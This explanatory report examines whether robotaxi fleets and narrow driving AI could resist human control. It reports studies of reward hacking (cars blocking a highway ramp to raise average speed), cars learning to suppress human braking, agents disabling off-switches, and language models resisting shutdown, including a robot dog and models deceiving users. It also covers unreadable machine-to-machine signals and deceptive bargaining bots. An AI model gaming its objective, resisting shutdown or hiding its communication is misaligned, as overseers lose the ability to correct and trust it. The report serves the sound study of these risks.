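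Features that depend on knowing what people want require a less narrow system. According to Teslarati, Elon Musk predicted that a Tesla would use "reasoning" to drop its passengers at a shop's entrance and then pick a parking space. A fleet operator might gain still more from a system that could predict demand after a concert, staffing at the depots and the regulator's next request. That system would model its operators because doing so was useful for business.

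A company can also broaden its service without changing the driving software. In August 2026 Waymo put an assistant based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, into its new Ojai vehicles. Passengers can ask it to change the temperature or explain a monument. According to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026), the assistant runs entirely independently of the driving software. Tesla's finance chief said in January that the chatbot Grok was in use across the company's fleet (Fortune, 2026), but a chatbot's presence in a car is not evidence that it has any part in driving.

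Another reason to doubt that a narrow product will stay narrow is that the method behind it may be general. Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* (2021) gives the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. DeepMind then had it learn chess, and within a day it was the world's best player. It also learned the Japanese game shogi. It could not have learned to design rockets, because rocket design is not a game that a program can play against itself. Alexander worried that learning programs would master more and more kinds of task, including some that nobody intended. He saw no danger that a formula for parole decisions would become superintelligent.

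The comparison is less alarming for a fleet than it first appears. A network that DeepMind trained on Go cannot play chess, and someone would have to train that network or another one on chess first. Robotaxis likewise run a model that has already been trained, and Waymo tests and approves changes before they reach the road. The general training method stays with the company, where staff decide what to train next. Since 2021, however, a driving model can start from a model trained on much of what people have written, whereas AlphaZero started learning each game with only the rules.

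### How companies use general models for driving

A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. Companies train such models on enormous collections of both, which gives them some knowledge of most subjects. In *EMMA* (2024), Hwang and colleagues at Waymo framed driving tasks as questions for Gemini so that they could use its general knowledge of the world. Their model received camera images and produced its answers, including the path the car should take, as plain text.

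Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the hybrid design of the company's taxis. A fast component combines data from the cameras, lidar and radar to identify the objects around the car. A slower one, a vision-language model trained with Gemini, interprets the scene. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lanes beside it may be physically clear, but the slower component can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Another component uses both results to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, explains in *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the fast component is needed because "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car.

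Waymo does not run the largest versions of these models in its cars. It trains smaller models to reproduce their behaviour, a process called distillation. It also trains the smaller models in a simulator that it introduced in February (Waymo, 2026). The simulator uses Genie 3, a general-purpose model for generating virtual worlds, to create events that rarely happen on real roads.

Before a Waymo car follows a path, a separate validation layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic law. Some competitors instead favour "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends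 also favour Waymo, which has a 15-year head start.

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published more detail about its Alpamayo models, which other companies can adapt. The design in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) accepts any off-the-shelf vision-language model. NVIDIA used its own Cosmos-Reason, which it had trained on 3.7 million questions and answers to give it physical common sense. The curated set of driving videos contained only 24,700 examples. After further training on driving, the model writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and a specialised decoder turns this into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. In difficult cases, its plans were up to 12% more accurate than those of a version that produced only a path, and in simulation it left the road 35% less often. It also ran in a test car with a delay of 99 milliseconds.

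A larger model does not necessarily drive much better. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 1,434 difficult recorded scenes. The model proposed six paths for each scene, and the closest was on average 0.911 metres from the path the car had taken. An earlier model with 10 billion parameters averaged 0.916 metres, half a centimetre more. The model before that was also that size but averaged 1.22 metres, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, so changes other than size had helped far more. In simulation, where a model's driving affects what happens next, the largest model scored 1.50 and its predecessor 1.37, with overlapping margins of error. These results are some evidence that driving skill levels off as models grow, although they come from a single family of models.

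General models remain hard to beat, however, at making sense of strange scenes. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on NVIDIA's own test of reasoning about unfamiliar driving situations, while Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433. Alpamayo did better on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, scoring 79.2 against 64.1 for Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro. If general models keep improving at this kind of reasoning, companies will have good reason to keep building driving systems on them.

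Wayve's LINGO-2 model combines images, language and driving actions, and can both control a car and explain its driving. In NVIDIA's *Riding the Wayve of AV 2.0, Driven by Generative AI*, Kendall said that a developer could bring in "the knowledge of all the texts" and apply general reasoning to the road. Companies sometimes use "general" more narrowly. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall's example of a "general purpose intelligence" was software that could drive many kinds of car with different sensors. Teslarati also reports that Tesla plans to extend its network, which uses only cameras, to a robot, but this differs from building on a model trained on text from the internet.

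### What changes when the breadth is imported

Ten years of driving would probably never teach a car what a recall is. But the training data of a model trained on a large share of the internet includes material about recalls, mechanics, regulators and off switches, and many stories about machines that resist being turned off. Such a model can easily meet one of the three conditions for resisting control, representing its operators. This does not mean it meets the other two, planning far ahead and having actions that affect those operators. Alpamayo's paths end after 6.4 seconds, and the vision-language model in Waymo's cars can only send hints to the component that plans the path.

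How much of a large model's general knowledge ends up in the car depends on distillation, which trains a student model to match its teacher on driving scenes. The teacher's knowledge of burning cars should carry over because it affects driving, while most of its knowledge of employment law should not. But distillation does not specifically remove unrelated knowledge, and more would remain if the student began as a small general model. Driving scores don't measure that remaining knowledge, so engineers would have to test the student on subjects unrelated to driving.

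General models are too slow to control the steering directly, but speed matters much less for other jobs in the company. A dispatcher can take several seconds to decide where an idle car should wait, and a maintenance plan can take an hour. If a company gave these jobs to a general model, it would add knowledge of people to the part of the fleet that already plans furthest ahead and has some influence over repairs. The driving systems described above do not use general models this way, but nothing in their design would prevent a company from adding one, and the savings might be attractive.

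Shared base models also create a danger unrelated to a system's aims. Competing companies may build on the same model, and a flaw in it could then appear in several fleets at once. NVIDIA counted more than 600,000 downloads of Alpamayo models by August 2026, and it lets companies sell products distilled from the newest one. The download count doesn't show how many cars use the models, and each company adds its own training and tests, but a common-mode failure could still affect more than one operator's fleet.

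### Narrow systems as a safer alternative

Some researchers want developers to build narrow systems deliberately, as a safer way to get the benefits of AI. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that highly capable AI need not be a single agent. It could consist of many services that each perform a bounded task, including developing new services. A fleet built this way would use separate programs for driving, dispatch and maintenance. Such a separation kept the dispatcher in the retrofit example from avoiding repairs. However, a program that handles demand and repairs together can schedule both more efficiently, which would tempt companies to merge the services again.

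In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain more exactly why narrowness should help. They identify three ingredients of agency: intelligence (including knowledge), affordances (the actions open to the system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers of lost control, so removing any one would deal with most of those dangers. A driving system is one of their examples of an agent with narrow intelligence, and its makers can restrict it further by letting it do nothing except drive.

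Bengio and colleagues also list distillation from a general model as a way of making a narrow one, since the distilled model need not be general itself. By their account, the distillation Waymo and NVIDIA do may be a safety measure as well as a way to save computing power. But they write only that narrow agents "might be operated safely" if their limits make the remaining risk small enough, and they warn that such agents could still collude with one another, which is a concern when thousands of cars run the same software.

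For additional protection, they propose a guardrail, a separate AI without goals of its own that would predict whether an action could cause harm and block it if the risk were too high. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks. Waymo's validation layer does a much simpler version of this job. It checks one car's path at a time, so it might stop that car from running a red light but would not detect that 500 cars were staying away from their depots.

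In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which offers a similar analysis, the physicist Anthony Aguirre is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to prevent their development but allow powerful tools that lack this combination. A robotaxi already has a good deal of autonomy and skill, so whether a much better one would remain acceptable under such a policy would depend mainly on whether it stayed narrow.

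Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, responds to such hopes by saying that narrow systems that do not optimise may exist, but will not matter. He presumably means that someone will still build a general system that does optimise, and that having many safe cars would not prevent this. This is a serious objection to relying on developers to choose narrow systems voluntarily, but a weaker one to Aguirre's proposal, which would restrict general systems by law. The objection has little bearing on whether a fleet is itself dangerous. A dispatcher that maximises trips does optimise something, and a driving system with no influence on humanity's long-term future could still matter a great deal to a city if all its cars stopped at once.

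Laws that treat narrow and general AI systems differently have to decide how to treat a narrow system derived from a general model. The European Union's AI Act counts a model as general-purpose if it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and it places duties on the company that provides the model. Driving software built on such a model is a separate, downstream system, and the Act leaves motor vehicles largely to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Since the definition depends on what a model can do, a teacher model might meet it even if a student distilled from it can only drive and does not. This distinction is reasonable if distillation removes the teacher's other abilities, but a regulator could not tell from driving tests alone whether it had.

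### When a general model runs the fleet

Suppose a company puts a general model in charge of its fleet, and the model uses the cars against people. A sceptic could reply that this is a risk from general AI and that the cars are incidental. Changing one part of the scenario at a time can test this claim.

A model that can plan over months, write software and persuade people is dangerous even without any cars, if it has only an internet connection. It probably has better ways to cause a catastrophe than driving, and Waymo's present fleet would add very little to the danger. The sceptic therefore seems to be right about human extinction, because almost all the danger comes from the general model.

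If today's driving software replaced the general model in the same cars, a hijacker could still try to take command of the fleet, a faulty update could still disable it, and a city could still depend on it too heavily. None of these risks involves general AI, so the reply does not apply to them.

The harder case is a general model that can act only through the fleet. It has no internet access and cannot run code elsewhere. It assigns trips, recommends when cars should go in for repairs, and writes reports for the staff. The narrow dispatcher could only keep cars away from depots, but a general model could also write to the maintenance manager that the safety part was not urgent. A list of forbidden vehicle movements would not cover that message, though the people endangered would still be those in and around the 500 defective cars.

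Calling this a risk from general AI is accurate but does not help much to prevent it. The fleet operator decides which reports the model writes and who checks them. If the operator bought the model as scheduling software and tested it only on schedules, nobody would have looked for a misleading message to the maintenance manager.

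## Experiments on what driving systems learn from their objectives

A reward function can reward the wrong behaviour even in software far too simple to write a misleading message. Anyone who has the formula can check which behaviour it rewards without training a driving system.

### The crash rates that published formulas accept

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for 19 papers on driving by reinforcement learning (training by reward). They studied ten of the papers in detail, and for nine of those they had to ask the researchers for information the papers left out. The systems were narrow research controllers and are now dated, but the faults were very common.

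One of their eight checks is whether a formula rewards good results or only particular habits. In 13 of the 19 papers, the formula rewarded habits, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

Another check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine formulas that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher score. The formula published with CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use, gave one point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for a total wreck. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashed halfway scored 501 and the parked car scored 0. A completed trip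 scored 1,003, so the formula still favoured arriving safely over crashing. Its fault would matter when the choice was between a dangerous trip and no trip, for example in thick fog.

Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before a formula gave staying parked a higher score than driving. One calculation uses the formula from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues about crossing a junction. The car loses 0.01 points for every 0.2-second step and 10 points for a crash, and gains 1 point for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that a parked car waits out the full time limit of 20 seconds, or 100 steps.

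| What the car does | Points for time | Points for the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes halfway across | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stays parked | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reaches the other side | −0.2 | +1 | +0.8 |

Suppose the car succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise crashes. Driving and staying parked have the same average score when

0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*) = −1,

which gives *p* = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. The formula therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one crossing in six. At that rate the car completes 5.06 crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, and the crash comes halfway through another one, so the car covers (5.06 + 0.5) × 20 metres, or roughly 110 metres, per crash.

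Even the strictest of the nine formulas would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 has. One formula came from a racing game, where crashes matter less, and all the results depend on assumed speeds and distances. But no reasonable change to those assumptions would close a gap that large.

A lenient formula can help early in training, when the software crashes constantly and a large penalty for crashing may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues respond that engineers can avoid this by starting with a controller that already drives fairly well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. Few researchers seem to have designed their formulas so deliberately. All eight teams that described their methods had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This catches faults that appear in the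 test, but does little to catch those that appear only on roads or in weather the test left out.

### Stronger controllers make the mistake worse

A flawed reward formula may do little harm while the controller is too weak to exploit it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested what happens when a narrow controller becomes more capable. In a traffic simulation, the controller had to merge cars from a ramp onto a highway. The goal was to shorten the average journey time, but the formula rewarded a high average speed. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

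An example with invented numbers shows why this scores well. If 20 cars pass at 100 km/h while one stands on the ramp, the average speed is about 95 km/h. If the last car merges and all 21 slow to 90 km/h, the average is 90 km/h. Blocking the ramp therefore scores higher, even though the people waiting there never reach their destination. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same behaviour in a similar simulation, where the car on the ramp stops indefinitely.

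This is probably the most useful of the driving experiments for judging what a far more capable fleet would do. The larger networks were better at maximising their reward formula but did worse at the task people wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that it often consists of optimising the objective exactly as written. The networks remained narrow, and nothing in the simulation required them to know that people wanted something else.

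Reward design for driving has received more attention since 2021, but the old faults persist. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, still found reward formulas that were too crude, and most of them summed several aims into one number. It also found that researchers seldom examine how a formula affects traffic as a whole, which is where the ramp experiment went wrong.

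Several groups have proposed repairs. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) ranks the objectives instead of adding them, so that in principle no amount of progress can make up for a collision. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the engineers' formula using people's preferences between behaviours. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), AI agents write the formula. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* argues that formulas written by language models still combine all the objectives into a single number.

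Stating the aim in plain language does not remove the difficulty either. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) turns written descriptions into reward functions and includes a merging task. One description specifies a reward based on the speeds of all vehicles, which is expected to prevent congestion. This reward is close to the measure that led the larger networks to block the ramp.

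Commercial fleets may depend less on such reward formulas. Software that imitates human drivers, as Tesla's does, has no crash penalty for engineers to get wrong. But it also copies human habits, and a company that adds reward-based training to improve on those habits has to write a formula again.

### A traffic jam that no car intends

An objective can harm everyone else even when it is exactly what the owner wants, unlike the formula in the ramp experiment, which its designers would have rejected. Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, simulated privately owned driverless cars in downtown San Francisco. After dropping off its owner, each car must pass the time as cheaply as possible until the owner needs it again. It can look for free parking, go home, or cruise around.

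Cruising in an electric car costs its owner less per hour than parking it downtown, and cruising slowly costs the least. Owners who paid for parking downtown paid $2.94 an hour on average. Driving at 14 km/h, the average speed on the main downtown streets in the afternoon peak, costs $1.98 an hour. At 2 km/h each kilometre costs more, about 24 cents instead of 14, but the car covers so few kilometres that an hour costs only $0.48.

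In the simulation, a cruising car that reaches a junction turns into the street with the slowest traffic, or the one with more cars if two are equally slow. Its arrival slows the traffic there a little, so the next car to reach the junction is more likely to turn the same way. The same few streets gradually fill with slow-moving cars. Each car follows a sensible rule for saving its owner money. The cars don't communicate, and none has congestion as its goal.

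Speeds fell below 2 km/h with 4,000 cruising cars, less than 15% of the number parked downtown at the busiest time. Cars that turned at random also slowed as their numbers grew, but stayed about 5 km/h faster. When Millard-Ball removed a rule that kept cars out of streets where traffic had almost stopped, speeds fell below 0.5 km/h.

Cruising was the cheapest choice for 40% of trips, and the average cost of parking fell from $4.66 to $0.48 a trip. Millard-Ball estimated that vehicle travel to, from and within downtown would more than double because cheaper parking would attract more drivers.

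Millard-Ball offers these figures as an illustration, not a prediction. The simulation left out buses, deliveries and ordinary traffic, so real streets would be slower still, but it also left out any response from the city or the owners of car parks. Millard-Ball wrote the rule that made the cars look for slow streets; the cars were narrow controllers of the simplest kind and did not learn it. The study is good evidence of the rule's effects and of who would profit from it, but it does not establish that a car trained to save money would discover the rule.

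Robotaxis would have less reason to cruise, since they can go on to another passenger. But a fleet large enough for the rush hour has many idle cars at midday, and its owner also saves money if they cruise instead of parking. Even if the cars drove better, the incentive would remain unless their owners were charged for time on the road. Millard-Ball calculates that a charge of $3.52 would cancel the advantage of cruising where parking costs $4 an hour.

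### How narrow controllers learn from interruptions

None of these cars had anything to gain by resisting the people in charge. In other research, people can interrupt a learning system in ways that lower its score, so it could gain by resisting them.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two hypothetical self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars earn points for speed and lose a few for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but never when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns that it travels faster when it tailgates, so it stays close and Adam stops braking, even though his brakes still work.

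This is a thought experiment about narrow controllers, not a test. It shows that a car could learn to suppress human intervention without representing Adam or his fear, because it needs to learn only the link between distance and speed. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the problem can arise when each car learns only from its own actions. They also proved that removing the interrupted moments from the training data prevents it, provided the system can detect those moments. A fleet operator could presumably detect them, because a car can record when somebody takes over.

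Leike, Martic and colleagues tested small, narrow learners that moved around a grid. In the off-switch task of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a simulated warehouse robot earns 50 points for reaching its goal and loses one point per step. On the way it must cross a square that halts it half the time, and a halted robot keeps losing points until the run ends after 100 steps. The robot can take a short detour over a button that disables the halting mechanism.

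The learning algorithm A2C learned to use the button, but another algorithm, Rainbow, did not. This was because they learn differently, not because one is more intelligent. A2C learns from what happens to it, including the halts, whereas Rainbow estimates how good each action would be if it could always follow its best plan afterwards. Rainbow ignored the halts only after a small change to how it recorded them. Engineers may therefore be able to prevent this kind of resistance by choosing a suitable learning method, but they could also create it by accident.

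The kind of interruption also affects whether a learner resists. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tested a simulated narrow learner that could disable its overseer. When the overseer stopped the learner, the learner frequently disabled it in all five runs of each version. When the overseer corrected the learner instead, the probability of this rounded to zero. This fits the theoretical incentive to avoid shutdown, since a correction usually interferes less with a learner's objective than a full stop does. For a fleet, it suggests that sending a car on a different route would lead to less resistance than parking it for ten days.

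Researchers have also tried to train the incentive away. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained small gridworld agents to collect coins without preferring longer runs to shorter ones. The agents learned this almost perfectly and still collected coins efficiently in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up coins it could have collected by running for longer, and that this loss can be very large. A dispatcher trained in the same way might accept a recall but neglect maintenance that would bring no benefit until next month.

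### Language models that do not stop when told

Most of the newest experiments on shutdown test general language models rather than driving systems. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven models during software tasks, 63,000 times in total. They told each model to stop and gave it a way to check that the order was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on two sets of test tasks, and in 1.4% of cases in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest rate on one of the two task sets, at 11.7%.

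When the models had no way to check the order, Qwen's rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. In most of these cases the models carried on working without refusing the order or asking for more time. Some models made the opposite mistake and obeyed false orders. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine order, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 false orders that the researchers had planted in its files. Fleet operators face the same trade-off, because a car that obeys every order to stop will also obey a forged one.

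On the harder set of tasks, 39% of the models' non-compliant answers included the explanation that the order was suspicious, and 22% included the explanation that the task came first. These may not be the real reasons, but they depend on a kind of reasoning about orders and authority that a narrow driving system can't do.

Other tests have found far higher rates. In one that Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and announced a shutdown partway through. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that this is weak evidence about catastrophes, since nothing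 serious was at stake and much of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions. *The Law of Stop* (2026) adds that models often suspect they are in a test, and that nobody knows how often they resist in ordinary use.

The experiment closest to one on a vehicle used a robot dog. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a general language model controlled the dog and was told to patrol a room. It could see through the dog's camera, and a person could press a large red button to shut the dog down. The model took steps to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. With only ten physical trials, the true rate for them could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Explicitly telling the model to allow the shutdown reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it in simulation.

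Although this experiment used a robot, its result is not about driving software. The model in the dog knew what a shutdown button is and could change the robot's code, whereas a narrow driving system can do neither. The result would be much more relevant to a company that let a general model run its dispatch centre. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, describes a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. That study would also be much more relevant to such a company, because a fleet's software manager has to retire old versions.

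### When training on one task changes another

Companies that build driving software from general models face a further uncertainty, because training a general model on a narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) investigates this in language models. One side effect it tries to produce is resistance to shutdown, which includes pleading to keep running and bargaining over the decision. The 32 keywords forbidden in the training data include "off switch" and "survival", so the data has to produce the behaviour without naming it. The paper tries to create this side effect deliberately, and ordinary driving data may well cause nothing similar. But a company could not rule out such an effect just by searching its data for suspicious words.

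Side effects of training can change much less in a controller that has only learned to drive. Extra training on flooded roads might alter how a car brakes for a puddle, which could be dangerous, but it could not make the controller produce pleas against being shut down.

The experiments on narrow controllers are strong evidence that people easily misstate objectives, but they are poor tests of whether a narrow driver would plan against its operators. The gridworld robot had a million steps of practice on a grid where researchers had placed the button within reach. Millard-Ball's cars looked only one street ahead, and the cars on the ramp had no operator to resist. In a better test, researchers would train a narrow dispatcher to plan several weeks ahead, then announce a kind of recall it had never encountered. If the dispatcher moved cars out of the mechanics' reach before the recall began,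 practice with earlier recalls would not be enough to explain the move.

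## Experiments on how machines coordinate and whether people can follow it

In Millard-Ball's simulation, cars jammed San Francisco's streets without sending each other messages, and several of the other clearest results on machine coordination involve no messages either. Some machines do exchange messages, including some made up of numbers that no engineer can read. People who worry about a fleet acting as one usually have these unreadable messages in mind.

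### Three forms of coordination

Suppose two driverless cars are approaching a junction, and a parked truck hides each from the other.

The cars might use standard messages with fixed fields. Each car broadcasts its position, speed and heading, and whether it is braking. The car that receives the message calculates that its path crosses the sender's and slows down. An engineer who recorded the exchange could read it and check the calculation.

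Cars might instead share learned features. A driving network turns a lidar scan into a large grid of numbers, and its later layers turn the grid into a list of objects. One car can send its grid to another car, whose network merges it with its own grid. Training adjusted the network until the list of objects was accurate, and nobody assigned meanings to the numbers in the grid, so an engineer could learn very little from a recording of them without the network that uses them.

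The cars might instead rely on a convention, without sending messages. If both run the same policy, and it always lets the car on the right go first, the car on the left will yield once they can see each other. Nobody has to write such a rule, because when copies of the same software meet at thousands of simulated junctions, training strengthens any shared habit that prevents collisions.

A shared policy can also produce joint behaviour that helps nobody. In 2024 Waymo's cars had a rule to honk when another vehicle reversed too close. More than two dozen of them shared a San Francisco parking lot, where they honked at one another, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo told CBS News that the rule had worked well in the city but that it had not expected so much honking in its own lots.

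*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI systems into, roughly, miscoordination, where the systems fail to achieve a shared aim; conflict, where they pursue incompatible aims; and collusion, where they cooperate at someone else's expense. In one of its case studies, driving systems that have not practised together fail to coordinate. Identical cars in one fleet should mostly avoid this problem with each other, because each has in effect practised with itself. They are more likely to have trouble with another company's cars, which may drive differently. Within a single fleet, collusion is more worrying, because all the cars have the same objective and the people who suffer may be outside the cars.

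### What one car can send another

The standard American format is the Basic Safety Message, which a car broadcasts ten times a second. With its security signature, each message is usually about 300 bytes, so a car sends roughly 0.02 megabits per second (Mbps). *V2X-DSC* (2026) gives a typical feature map as 64 numbers for each cell of a 256 by 256 grid, or 4.2 million numbers. At ten maps a second, a car would have to send more than 1,000 Mbps, over 50,000 times the rate for safety messages. The radios cars use for this carry between 10 and 100 Mbps at best, and nearby cars may have to share that capacity.

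Engineers accept the size because cars can locate other vehicles much more accurately when they share what they see. In *V2VNet*, Wang, Manivasagam and colleagues (2020) recreated recorded traffic in a simulator and let up to seven cars share features with others within 70 metres. Each car's network combined the grids it received, correcting for the senders' positions and for delays. On a 100-point measure of how accurately the network located other vehicles, a car on its own scored 68.5 and a car with shared features scored 89.9. The gain was more than 60 points for vehicles that were completely or mostly hidden.

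The same experiment included a readable alternative, in which the cars exchanged lists of the vehicles they had detected and where they expected those vehicles to go. This scored 86.3, so about 83% of the improvement did not depend on unreadable messages. However, the lists led to more false detections, which could make a car brake for something that is not there.

Wang and colleagues compressed their features by a factor of 417 and estimated a delay of only 9 milliseconds on a 25 Mbps link, which implies about 28 kilobytes per message. In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) drove three cars past a roadside sensor, measured the radio connections between them, and found much longer delays. Their version of V2VNet sent 10 megabytes per frame, apparently without the compression, and each frame took about 64 seconds to arrive, too late to be useful. With three partners, the system's detection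 score fell from 0.81 on a hypothetical unlimited network to 0.32 on the real one, slightly below the 0.34 to 0.38 that cars achieved alone.

Compression would have helped a great deal, but perhaps not enough. Those 64 seconds imply a data rate of around 1.2 Mbps, at which even a 28-kilobyte message takes almost a fifth of a second. The best method that Wu and colleagues tested scored 0.75 on the real network, but it needed nearly 0.9 seconds to send one frame from all three partners, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 12 metres.

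In *CooperDrive*, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Toyota equipped two minivans to exchange their positions and lists of detected objects, and left the planning software unchanged. They decided against sharing features because the usual methods would have needed over 660 Mbps. At junctions with poor visibility, the share of planning steps that broke a safety limit, such as a minimum distance, fell from 18% to 2%. The shortest predicted time to a collision rose from about 2 seconds to 6.6. The whole process, from sensing to planning, took 89 milliseconds on average.

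| What a car sends | Readable? | Approximate data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Safety Message | Yes | 0.02 Mbps |
| List of detected objects (Qu and colleagues) | Yes | 0.09 Mbps |
| Compressed features (Wang and colleagues) | No | 2 Mbps |
| Uncompressed feature map (*V2X-DSC*) | No | More than 1,000 Mbps |

For now, the readable format is also the practical one. Better compression or faster radios could change this, most likely in a fleet with a single owner. *SimBEV2X* (2026) points out that feature sharing assumes every car extracts features with an identical network, and that accuracy drops sharply otherwise. One company can meet that requirement with a software update, while competitors would have to agree on a common network.

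### Agents that develop their own signals

In feature sharing, engineers decide what the messages are for, but researchers have also let agents work out their own signals, rewarding them only for completing a task together. Satwik Kottur and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in their 2017 paper *Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog*. One program could see one of 64 possible objects, each with a shape, a colour and a style, and another had to ask about it and report two of the three properties. Given a large set of meaningless symbols, the programs solved the game almost perfectly on the objects they had trained with. But their code resembled a code book with arbitrary entries, with no separate symbols for "red" or "square", and it failed on many new objects. When the researchers cut the number of symbols and removed one program's memory of the conversation,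 the programs developed a more orderly code, in which symbols stood for particular properties.

The result suggests that training produces unreadable signals by default when nothing rewards clarity. It also suggests that engineers can push signals towards a form people understand by limiting what the agents can use. But the game was tiny, and nobody knows how well such limits would work on cars.

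A better-known experiment that year came from Facebook. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis and colleagues trained two programs to bargain over books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each program. The programs first learned from several thousand negotiations between people. They then practised against each other, scoring points for the value of the items they obtained. When both kept learning, their English turned into strings that repeated phrases such as "to me" many times.

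In June 2017, Facebook researchers reported that two programs they were training to negotiate had drifted away from ordinary English. They wanted programs that could bargain with people, so they kept one program fixed while the other learned, which kept the conversation closer to English. A month later, many newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut down an AI system in alarm because it had invented a secret language. The researchers had made a routine change to an experiment, and the programs had nothing to communicate about except how to divide a few items.

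In a more interesting result that the press largely overlooked, some of the programs negotiated as if they valued an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later give it up as a concession. They did this in plain English, but a person reading the conversation might still have missed the deception, because the conversation did not reveal what each item was worth to the programs.

### Cars that coordinate in ordinary language

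Several groups now propose that cars send each other messages in ordinary sentences. A car might write that it is letting a cyclist pass and will then turn left. *LangCoop* (2025) argues that operators could understand and check these messages, and that cars with different sensors, and even human drivers, could take part. *CoopReflect* (2025) also objects that sharing learned features leaves human drivers with only what they can see for themselves. Its simulated cars use language models and improve their messages by trial and error.

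Messages in plain language are short enough to send between cars by radio, but they describe positions imprecisely and take time to generate. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres each second it spends generating one. *SafeCoop* (2025) reviews this work and reports that language alone can be sufficient for collaborative driving in many scenarios. Language seems best suited to decisions that can wait a few seconds, such as which car should back out of a blocked street. A list of objects with coordinates is better for warning other cars about a child behind a parked car, and engineers can read that too.

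Messages that start out in ordinary words can also become unreadable. The Facebook programs began with human English and drifted away from it as they practiced with each other. Cars that refine their messages by trial and error might do the same unless training rewards clarity as well as good driving. Even if the messages stay readable, they may leave out what determined a car's decision.

### Prices that rise without a message

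The most thorough research on machines that coordinate without communicating comes from economics. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated two competing sellers whose prices were set by learning programs. The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate. Each program had 15 possible prices and based its choice only on the last price that each seller had charged, so it could face 225 situations. It kept a table estimating the long-run profit from every price in every situation, 3,375 estimates in all. It mostly chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried one at random, and adjusted the estimate for the chosen price based on the resulting profit.

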